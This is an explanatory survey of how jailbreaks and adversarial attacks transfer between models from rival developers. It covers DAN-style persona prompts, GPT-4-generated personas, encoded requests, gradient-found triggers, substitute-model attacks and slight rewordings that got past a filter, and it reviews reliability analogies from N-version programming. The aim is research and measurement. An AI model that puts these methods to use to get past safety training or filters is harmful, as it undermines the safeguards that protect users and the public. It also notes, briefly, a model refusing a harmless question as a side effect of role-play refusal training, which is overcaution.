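# Transfer of jailbreaks and adversarial attacks across models from rival developers

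## What it means for a jailbreak to transfer, and what transfer is said to prove

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. People usually write a jailbreak against one particular model, but some jailbreaks also work on models from competing companies, even though each company has its own engineers and safety staff. Researchers call this transfer, and many of them see it as a clue that the fault may lie in how the whole industry trains its models. The opposing view is that each developer's own practices determine how easily its models break, and that a shared failure is one that several developers have not yet fixed.

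### Where refusals come from

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. The resulting network can continue almost any passage, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Developers add those habits in post-training by fine-tuning the network on sample conversations and then applying preference optimization, which shifts it towards the kinds of answer that raters prefer. Safety training is part of post-training. According to *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), developers use the same two methods again to prevent malicious or dangerous output. The preferences can come from people or from another AI system, as *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) notes.

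Safety training does not generally delete what a model learned in pretraining, so a model that refuses a request can usually still answer it. A jailbreak is an attempt to get that answer. Wei and colleagues define it as submitting a modified version of a harmful prompt in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to the original. They label garbled and off-topic replies "unclear", so a reply that doesn't refuse is not automatically a success.

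Companies that sell access to a model also run filters, classifiers and monitors around it as safeguards separate from its refusal training. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one failure does less damage. Someone who tries a jailbreak on a commercial service is therefore testing the model and its filters together, and when the attempt fails, the tester often cannot tell which of them stopped it. This complicates any test of transfer, because only the model's own refusal bears on how the company trained it.

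### Why attackers start from open models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it privately, inspect it, and compute gradients on it. The gradients show what changes to an input would make a refusal less likely. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending and receiving text through an interface the company controls.

An attacker who wants to break a closed model can develop the attack on an open one and then use it on the closed one. The idea is older than chatbots. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a paper on image and other classifiers, researchers trained a substitute model, crafted misleading inputs against it, and sent them to classification services run by Amazon and Google. Amazon's service misclassified about 96% of them and Google's about 89%, and building the substitute took only 800 queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning*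 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same method for language models, where some inputs found by automated search on open-weight models also work on closed systems.

An attacker builds a jailbreak on the source model, then tries it on a different model, the target model. Angell and colleagues call transfer "highly inconsistent", especially when the target has had heavy safety training.

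### Reading a transfer table

Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a simple rule such as a search for stock refusal phrases.

Suppose a researcher has three models, A, B and C, each from a different company. For each model, she finds one jailbreak that works well on it. She then tests each jailbreak, word for word, on all three models, using the same 100 harmful requests and collecting one answer per request. The numbers below are invented.

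| | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no jailbreak | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| Jailbreak built on A | 80% | 45% | 34% |
| Jailbreak built on B | 50% | 70% | 31% |
| Jailbreak built on C | 4% | 3% | 90% |

The diagonal cells (80, 70 and 90) are direct attacks, in which source and target are the same model. The other six cells in the lower three rows are transfer attacks. Jailbreaks transfer substantially between A and B in both directions. The jailbreak from A scores 34% on C, but this is only four points more than the 30% of requests that C answers with no jailbreak, as the top row shows. C is the easiest of the three to break directly, yet the jailbreak from C has almost no effect on A or B.

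The figures in that top row are sometimes high. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite a large evaluation in which the models answered between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests without any attack. When they read the requests, they found that many were harmless. A table built on such requests would show "transfer" almost everywhere.

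A cell can also show the transfer rate among only the attacks that succeeded on the source model. Suppose A's jailbreak worked on A for 80 of the 100 requests, and on B for 45 of those 80. The transfer rate is then 45% of all requests, or 56% of those on which the jailbreak worked on A. Angell and colleagues use the second kind of count, keeping only jailbreaks that are strong on the source model. Either method is defensible, but 45% in one paper and 56% in another may describe the same result.

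Two further choices, the number of tries and the judge, can change the reported rates even when the models stay the same. An attack success rate is the share of requests that succeed, so a researcher who draws many answers per request and counts any harmful one as a success will report a higher rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for a real comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and its rival had one. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. In another of their examples, two systems each give a harmful answer half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported rates still average 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to be too lenient with one system and too severe with the other. Two columns in a transfer table can therefore differ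 even if the models are equally vulnerable.

The table also shows the difference between universal and transferable jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests to a single model, while a transferable one works on more than one model. The jailbreak built on C succeeds 90% of the time on C but almost never on A or B, so it is close to universal but does not transfer. A text that worked for only one request, but on all three models, would transfer without being universal. Universality matters to safety testers because, as Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on such testing, a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so a misuser needs a jailbreak that works repeatedly.

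### Three findings that go by the same name

Exact transfer, which the table above measures, means that the same text works unchanged on the target model. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested this with payment agents instead of harmful requests. People competing for prize money had written thousands of messages meant to trick an AI agent into making payments its rules forbade. Uchibeke replayed the messages on 14 models from 8 developers. At the contest levels where the rules allowed some recipients and barred others, 73 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one model, and one beat five. That is weak exact transfer, though most of the attacks beat no model and so had no success to transfer. (Uchibeke's company makes the payment check that the benchmark also evaluates, but the comparison between models does not depend on that check.) The test did not measure how well contestants would have done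 if they could reword a message after seeing it fail.

In technique transfer, the same method works on the target model once the attacker has adapted the text. Vassilev and colleagues have this in mind when they write that ways around safeguards are "often common between different kinds of models". The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws, gives an example in its public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The notice lists eight AI services that fell to one jailbreak and seven that fell to another, with "almost the exact same syntax". A tester who may adjust the wording for each service can keep adjusting until something works, so success shows that the idea carries over, perhaps after some effort, but not that the original text would have worked. A few lines later, the notice describes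 the syntax as exactly the same, which would make it exact transfer. It gives no success rates that would settle the matter.

Common susceptibility, the weakest of the three claims, means that every model falls to some attack, though not necessarily the same one. Davies reports that testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but the time they needed varied greatly, and for some models it rose from about ten minutes to about seven hours over six months. Each of those systems might have fallen to a jailbreak that was useless on all the others. In the invented table, the diagonal shows common susceptibility, which would still hold if every transfer cell dropped to the level of the plain requests.

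If one unchanged text jailbreaks both model A and model B, then both are susceptible to at least one attack. This does not show that the method behind the text works well against B, since a string that automated search found on A may work on B by luck while the next fifty strings from the same search fail. It also does not show that a third model, C, is susceptible. The reverse inferences fail too, because every model can be breakable without any one technique working on all of them, and a technique can work on all of them without any one text doing so.

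### The argument from transfer to a common cause

The CERT Coordination Center draws a conclusion from its list of services: the near-identical wording "indicates a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) contains the same inference about models in general, that prompts which transfer exploit "shared weaknesses rather than isolated implementation details". Spelled out, with the last steps that people often leave unstated, the argument runs:

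1. Different companies built the models.
2. The companies' safety teams worked independently of one another.
3. The same jailbreak gets past all of the models.
4. Independent teams would seldom leave the same gap by coincidence, so the gap has a cause that the models share.
5. The only relevant thing the models share is the training paradigm: pretraining on large text collections, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for helpfulness and refusal.
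6. Therefore the training paradigm causes the weakness.

Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023, that jailbreaks are "inherent to how models are currently trained". They worked out what kinds of failure the training process should produce, then built attacks to check, whereas the argument above infers the cause from the shared failure.

Even the third premise, that the models share a failure, needs checking, because models can behave the same way without any of them failing. At one level of Uchibeke's contest, 809 of 1,293 messages got all fourteen models to request a payment. The rules approved the recipient, so Uchibeke counts this as shared behaviour and not as fourteen defeats. Testers can settle whether a failure is shared by running the test properly, but they need evidence from outside the transfer results to show that the teams are independent and that the paradigm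 is all they share.

Independence here means that knowing where one team failed would not help anyone guess where another did. Two models would then fail together at a rate equal to the product of their separate failure rates. There are reasons to doubt that safety teams meet this standard. Wei and colleagues describe a typical method of safety training, using preferences from people and from AI systems, that covers both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some services that are listed separately also share models. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has its own entry on the CERT Coordination Center's list but ran on models from OpenAI. Developers also receive the same warnings. Wei and colleagues sent their early results to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the CERT Coordination Center notified seven vendors of the same two jailbreaks in March and April 2025. Developers who use the same methods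 are more likely to leave the same gaps, and getting the same warnings makes them more likely to close those gaps at the same time. If the teams left the same gap because they had copied the same published method, the cause would be shared, but any one developer could remove it by using a different method.

DeepSeek, the only vendor whose reply the CERT Coordination Center printed, classed the report as a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural flaw. Its statement was largely about whether the model had leaked internal information, and the company concluded that the supposed leak was a hallucination.

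Shared data is the obvious rival to the claim that the models have only the paradigm in common. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), gives a very small example in which two simple classifiers learn to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s, each from a different portion of the same collection of images. They end up with similar weights, so similar inputs fool them both. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports a stronger suggestion, made by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, that the vulnerability is not "necessarily tied to the standard training framework" but is a property of the dataset. Both cases concern classifiers, which an attacker pushes into a mistake, whereas a jailbreak draws out something the model is able to do, so the lesson may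 not carry over. Still, developers of chat models all pretrain on very large text collections, which probably overlap a good deal. Data is only one of several rival explanations, but two companies could follow different recipes on much the same text and share a weakness because of the text. When they share both the recipe and much of the text, nobody can tell from a jailbreak that works on both of their models which of the two is responsible.

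## Shared failures before chatbots: independently written programs and image classifiers, 1985 to 2022

Long before chatbots, engineers of safety-critical software had to ask whether programs written by separate teams fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on only one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used a pair of separately written programs in the A310's slat and flap controls, and Swedish State Railways used another pair for signals.

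Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other but let them consult any reference book. To be accepted, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

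Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million test inputs, just under 1%. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs. The failure rates that Knight and Leveson published imply about 127 such inputs if the versions failed independently, so joint failures were roughly ten times more common than expected. The excess was far larger for bigger groups. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, while independence implies less than one such case in the million tests. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

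Some of the shared faults were ordinary reasoning mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. One version with this second fault failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, each on an input that also broke the first. Versions from the two universities shared faults, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused them.

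They offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Or testing may catch one-off mistakes and miss common ones. They acknowledged that they had studied one problem, with short programs (327 to 1,004 lines) and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

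Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them and accused some critics of misstating what the experimenters had done. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made a more general case against assuming independence. It argued that experiments cannot confirm independence at the tiny failure rates that life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

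### How separate teams come to fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why independent work need not produce independent failures. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programmers whose versions would fail on it. Pick one programmer at random, and the chance that her version fails on x is θ(x). Pick a second who has had no contact with the first, and the chance that both versions fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). So far the two are independent, but only for that one input. Over all the inputs the program will meet, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average:

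P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. E[θ]² is the value expected under independence, and Var(θ) is the excess over that value.

Suppose that 20% of inputs are hard, that half of all programmers get each hard input wrong, and that nobody gets the others wrong. Each version then fails on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%, five times as many, and the four-point difference is the variance in failure probability across inputs. Even though the two programmers copied nothing from each other, their versions fail together because the same inputs are hard for both.

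An attacker in this example could look for an input that breaks version A and then try it on version B. B fails on 10% of all inputs but on half of those that break A, because the inputs that break A are the hard ones. This is a simple transfer attack, and it succeeds at five times B's ordinary failure rate even though A and B share no fault peculiar to the two of them.

Averaged over pairs of versions, failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input. This holds even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee work through a case in which a single version fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs, but up to a tenth of the programmers' versions fail on a few of them. If failures were independent, five versions voting together would improve on one by a factor of more than 100,000, but under the model the factor is about 100. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real values of θ and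 made theirs up, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. A particular pair of versions can also do better than average, and may even fail on entirely different inputs.

Later researchers interpreted θ as a measure of an input's difficulty. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls Eckhardt and Lee's paper the first major breakthrough in this kind of modelling and extends their model to versions that improve through debugging. Testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

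The formula weakens the argument that rival models share jailbreaks because they share a training paradigm. Teams can share a failure because they face the same hard problem, and telling a harmful request from a harmless one that looks like it may be hard under any training method. But θ depends on the population of programmers as well as on the input. The students who forgot the 180-degree case had probably all learned geometry in much the same way, and programmers taught differently might have found other inputs hard. Similarly, if every developer trains models by one recipe, the recipe helps determine which inputs are hard. The formula therefore explains how joint failures can arise without copying, but it cannot separate the difficulty of the task from the effects of shared training.

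### Image classifiers that make the same mistakes

Machine learning let researchers vary what each system learned from. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a neural network mislabel it. As *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts, they also found that one altered picture often fooled several networks, even those with different designs or trained on different subsets of the data. Researchers first attributed these errors to the erratic, highly nonlinear behaviour of deep networks. That makes transfer puzzling, because two networks that are each erratic in their own way should not fail on the same pictures.

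The 2014 paper instead argues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If someone shifts each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the total, and the average weight has size m, the total rises by ε × m × n. With thousands of pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the total. On this view, the direction of the shift matters more than the exact picture. The same shift would also raise the total in any other classifier with similar weights, and the paper suggests that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights because they have all learned to generalise from similar data.

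To test this, the researchers altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to two simpler models. When a linear classifier and the deep network both got a picture wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. With nine wrong digits to choose from, random guesses would agree about 11% of the time. The linear explanation fits the difference between the two simpler models, but even the less linear one agreed with the deep network far more often than chance. The researchers acknowledge that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

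The paper also tested a group of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds and decided by vote, much as in N-version programming. Pictures altered to fool just one of the twelve still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%.

Adding altered pictures to a network's training had a much larger effect, cutting its error rate on direct attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Pictures made to fool the ordinary network fooled this hardened one 19.6% of the time, while pictures made using the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Both networks had the same task and data, so one developer's choice of training could remove most of a shared failure. However, the hardened network had trained against the same attack method used in the test, so these figures don't show how well it would resist other methods.

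*Transferability in Machine Learning*, the 2016 paper with the attacks on Amazon's and Google's services, varied the learning method itself. Its authors divided 50,000 images of digits into five sets with no image in common and trained a model on each, repeating this for five different techniques. Among models of one technique, transfer ranged widely. Logistic regression models, which are close to linear, misclassified more than 94% of the pictures made to fool one another, and deep networks at least 49%. Next the authors trained one model per technique on all the images and tried each model's attacks on the others. A decision tree, which classifies through a series of yes-or-no splits, misclassified 87% of the pictures made to fool logistic regression. The deep network was the hardest to fool from outside, with rates between 0.8% and 38%. (The attack on the decision tree altered pictures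 much less than the other attacks did, which may explain some of the low rates.)

Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between models trained by different methods, at least among digit classifiers, since logistic regression and decision trees learn in quite different ways. Shared training data did not guarantee transfer, since the deep network's transfer rates were low.

### Commercial services as targets

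In the experiments described so far, the researchers owned every model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a deep network hosted online by the company MetaMind, and they could see only the label it gave each picture. They trained a substitute network on a very small set of images labelled by the service. They then generated new images in the regions where the substitute's output was changing fastest, had the service label those too, and repeated the cycle. MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of the pictures they altered to fool the substitute.

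Two features of the design count against reading this as evidence that separately built systems share their weaknesses. MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained the target classifiers automatically for the researchers' own accounts, so no company had tried to defend them. Papernot and colleagues had also trained their substitute on the target's answers, which made the two models similar. An attacker who uses an existing open-weight language model has not fitted it to a target's answers, although its developer may have done so by training it on a commercial chatbot's replies.

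The headline rates also count any wrong label as a success. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes a 2017 study by Liu and colleagues, on large models and a large set of images, in which attacks seeking any wrong label transferred easily. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, rarely produced that label on a second model. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports the same contrast from other experiments. A jailbreak is closer to a targeted attack, because only an on-topic answer counts, so the high transfer rates from vision are a poor guide to how well jailbreaks should transfer. Later attempts to jailbreak chat models with altered images often failed to transfer.

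### Fragile features in shared data

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how similar separately trained classifiers are. A classifier's decision boundary is where its label changes in the space of possible inputs. The paper found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in every kind of direction, including those unrelated to an attack. It estimated that the alterations that fool a model fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of this space. The models had therefore learned broadly similar functions, which led them to make some of the same mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases where attacks do not transfer, and concluded that a developer might be able to block transferred attacks even on a model that is still vulnerable to direct ones.

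In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the weakness lies in the dataset, which would explain this similarity. Pictures contain patterns, such as faint textures, that predict the label well but that people don't notice, and a slight alteration can reverse them. The proposal calls these patterns non-robust features. A network trained only for accuracy tends to use them, and another network trained on similar pictures will probably learn the same ones, so an attack that reverses such a pattern fools both. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* notes that this account also explains why transfer occurs regardless of the classifier's design, since the pattern is in the data.

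In their main experiment, the researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new collection looked wrongly labelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. A fresh network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It could only have learned this from the invisible alterations, which must therefore contain patterns that predict the label in ordinary pictures. A further comparison tied these patterns directly to transfer, because the network designs that learned best from the alterations also tended to be the ones that transferred attacks fooled most often.

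In one reply from a published exchange the same year, Preetum Nakkiran built altered pictures that fooled the network he made them on but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on these pictures with the switched labels learned nothing useful. He concluded that some adversarial examples are just quirks of a single model. The claim of Ilyas and colleagues therefore does not explain every adversarial example, but Nakkiran's result fits their account of transfer rather well, since the alterations without shared features were also the ones that did not transfer.

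*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* goes further, arguing that transfer would be impossible if models learned distinct, robust features. This claim was hypothetical, and nobody had produced such a set of models for ordinary photographs. In 2022, *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* still listed both non-robust features and linearity as candidate explanations.

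### Triggers for language models

Text is harder to attack in this way, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word or part of a word. Wallace and colleagues showed in 2019 that gradients could still guide the choice of replacements. They looked for short strings, which they called universal adversarial triggers, that push a model towards a chosen output when added to almost any input. They found triggers for models that judge sentiment, infer how two sentences relate and answer questions about a passage. They also found triggers that made GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, produce racist text.

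The triggers also transferred to models other than the one used to find them. For GPT-2, triggers found on a small version were tested on a larger version, so the test involved only one developer. GPT-2 also had no safety training, so the triggers had no refusals to overcome.

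## 2023: persona prompts that worked on several companies' chatbots

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse many kinds of request before releasing it on 30 November 2022, and users soon looked for ways round the refusals. The best-known early method was the persona jailbreak, a prompt that has the model play a character who would not refuse. One character, DAN (short for "do anything now"), appeared on Reddit on 15 December, according to Know Your Meme. Its author, called Walker in a press report in the AI Incident Database, claimed to want only to let ChatGPT be itself, not to turn it evil. OpenAI repeatedly made DAN prompts ineffective, as Vice reported, and users wrote new ones. By April 2023, the people writing jailbreaks included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and professors, and they were also trying to jailbreak Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard (Fortune, 2023). A website called Jailbreak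 Chat collected the prompts and let visitors vote on them.

### The prompts that users shared

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks, posted to Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but one Discord user refined 36 of them over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT) to GPT-4 and Bard. On one site that required users to name the target model, about 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, so trying them on other companies' models is a reasonable test of transfer.

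The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into families with similar wording and took five from each of the 11 largest. They combined each of the 55 prompts with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and sent every combination five times to each of six models from five developers, not including Anthropic. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the subject did not count.

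| Model (developer) | All topics, plain question | All topics, average jailbreak | Illegal activity, plain question | Illegal activity, average jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41% | 69% | 5% | 52% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44% | 69% | 1% | 54% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 53% | 56% | 13% | 49% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 60% | 68% | 11% | 47% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 48% | 66% | 7% | 53% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 86% | 87% | 77% | 77% |

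The models already answered the plain questions at least 41% of the time, because the restricted topics included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which they often helped with anyway. On such topics a jailbreak could make a model less likely to answer. GPT-3.5, for example, declined to write campaign emails because the character it was playing had other interests. For the same reason, PaLM 2's overall rate barely changed. The jailbreaks raised its rate on illegal activity from 13% to 49%, but lowered its rate on legal opinions from 91% to 66%.

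Questions about illegal activity are the better test because most of the models refused them when users asked plainly. With the same 55 prompts, the attacks succeeded about half the time on five of the six models. The prompts transferred unchanged, but to fewer independent developers than the table suggests. Two of the five models are OpenAI's, and Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, so its refusals came indirectly from OpenAI. Dolly, the sixth model, had hardly any refusals to overcome. Prompts written mostly for OpenAI's model therefore overcame the refusals of only two independent rivals, PaLM 2 and ChatGLM.

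The best prompt on each model succeeded at least 91% of the time across all topics. But Shen and colleagues picked the best prompt separately for each model, so these figures alone show only that every model was vulnerable to some prompt. Five prompts each succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were both made by OpenAI.

Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary requests for ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. They may therefore be hard inputs, in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, for any developer that wants to allow role-play.

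### How long the prompts lasted

One of the five strongest prompts had been online for more than 240 days, though it could have stopped working before then. To see how long the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues ran the 55 jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on June's and 10% on November's. The best prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 48%. The share of plain questions that the model answered stayed at about 41%, so OpenAI had not simply made it more cautious in general.

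The November version refused to do a simple sum when the request included one of the blocked jailbreaks. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks. Lightly reworded or misspelled copies evaded it, bringing the best prompt's success rate back up to as much as 86%, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original prompt's rate. OpenAI had blocked most of the prompts without removing the weakness they exploited. If an unchanged prompt fails on a rival's model, it might likewise be only because the rival has seen it before.

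### Persona prompts written by GPT-4

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, had GPT-4 write the persona prompts instead of collecting them from users. For each of 43 kinds of restricted content, GPT-4 produced a question and 15 prompts with characters likely to answer it. The researchers collected three replies per prompt from each target model, or 1,935 per model. Adding a persona raised the share of harmful replies from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Anthropic's Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna.

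This was exact transfer, because the researchers reused the prompts on Claude 2 and Vicuna without rewriting them. They changed only the placement, using the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) for GPT-4 and Vicuna, and the user's message for Claude 2, which did not support system prompts. Claude 2 produced harmful replies more often than GPT-4, even though the researchers had developed the method on GPT-4.

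GPT-4 also judged the replies. In a set of 300 that Shah and colleagues had labelled themselves, it missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates with a persona are probably higher. The low rates without a persona are weaker evidence of refusal than they seem, because GPT-4 would not write openly harmful questions and some of those it wrote were very mild. For the category of advocating genocide, it asked for thoughts on population control, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing. Part of the rise therefore comes from models voicing ugly opinions in character rather than giving help they had previously withheld. The breakdown by category fits this reading. Averaged over the three models, 96% of replies in the xenophobia category were harmful, against 10% for malware and 3% for theft.

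The same prompts also produced very different rates of harmful replies, such as 67% for Claude 2 and 2% for GPT-4 in the genocide category. Shah and colleagues concluded that their prompts expose "a common vulnerability across very different architectures and safeguards". Because Vicuna was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, Claude 2 provides most of the evidence for that claim.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

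*Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, proposed two failure modes that follow from training chat models in stages. This gave a reason to expect chatbots from different companies to share failures.

A model has competing objectives when two things it has learned to do conflict. For example, a publisher might train a chatbot to follow readers' instructions and never to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a reader asks it to play the detective and deliver the speech from the last chapter, it can't play the part well without naming the murderer, so it has to fail at one of its two tasks. Wei and colleagues put DAN in this category. Its detailed instructions draw on the model's training to do as users ask, and once a reply has begun in character, the model's pretraining makes a sudden refusal unlikely.

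They trace the conflict to what developers optimise. GPT-4's training built on that of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose objective has roughly this form:

score = reward from raters − β × drift from the earlier model + γ × fit to pretraining text

The developer chooses the weights β and γ. The reward favours safe answers, but the other two terms keep the model close to what it was before safety training, so even safety training balances safety against the model's earlier behaviour.

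Mismatched generalization means that a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot not to reveal the endings of its mystery novels, using only questions in English. If the model also learned Welsh in pretraining, a reader who asks in Welsh may get the murderer's name, because the model was never trained to refuse in that language. Wei and colleagues tested this with requests written in a standard computer encoding, which large models learn to read in pretraining but which safety training probably never covered.

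They tried these and other attacks on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. For comparison, they also tested four popular persona prompts from Jailbreak Chat, changing only the company and model names to suit each target.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Persona prompt 1 | 97% | 75% | 0% |
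| Persona prompt 2 | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Persona prompt 3 | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Persona prompt 4 | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Combination of several methods | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers also tested the combined attack, which exploited both failure modes, on another 317 requests they had not seen while designing it. It succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

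### Why a larger model might not help

Wei and colleagues did not expect scale alone to solve either problem. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same conflict between the objective's terms. It also gains more abilities in pretraining, and safety training has to cover each of them. For example, GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor relevant answers. GPT-4 could understand them, and gave harmful answers to about a third. The researchers concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter will miss harmful requests written in an encoding it cannot decode.

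All four persona prompts worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, contrary to the prediction that larger models are more vulnerable. But GPT-4 had also gone through more extensive safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. *HarmBench*, a later benchmark that compared 18 attack methods, found no sign that robustness depends on model size, according to *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation. This suggests that size alone does not make a model safer, but not that it makes a model more vulnerable.

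### What the two failure modes explain

Wei and colleagues based their case for a common cause on the failures that models shared and on a test of whether an attack's wording mattered for the reason they gave. One attack used instructions that made a refusal hard to phrase, and it succeeded on 25% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude. It never succeeded on either model when the instructions were reversed.

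The bottom row of the table shows that the models are all susceptible to jailbreaks, but not that the same attacks transfer between them. It counts a request as a success if any of 28 attempts worked, and a different attack may have worked on each model. Seven attacks that worked on between 19% and 75% of requests to GPT-4 never worked on Claude, including two of the persona prompts. If the shared recipe determined how a model fails, some of these should have worked on Claude.

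Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had specifically trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. With two of the four persona prompts, Claude refused to answer even a harmless question about a mythical creature, much as the later GPT-3.5 refused to do a sum. Anthropic had apparently accepted some loss of helpfulness to make Claude resist these prompts. The encoded requests, by contrast, worked about equally often on GPT-4 (11 of 32) and Claude (12 of 32), which suggests that neither company had defended against them.

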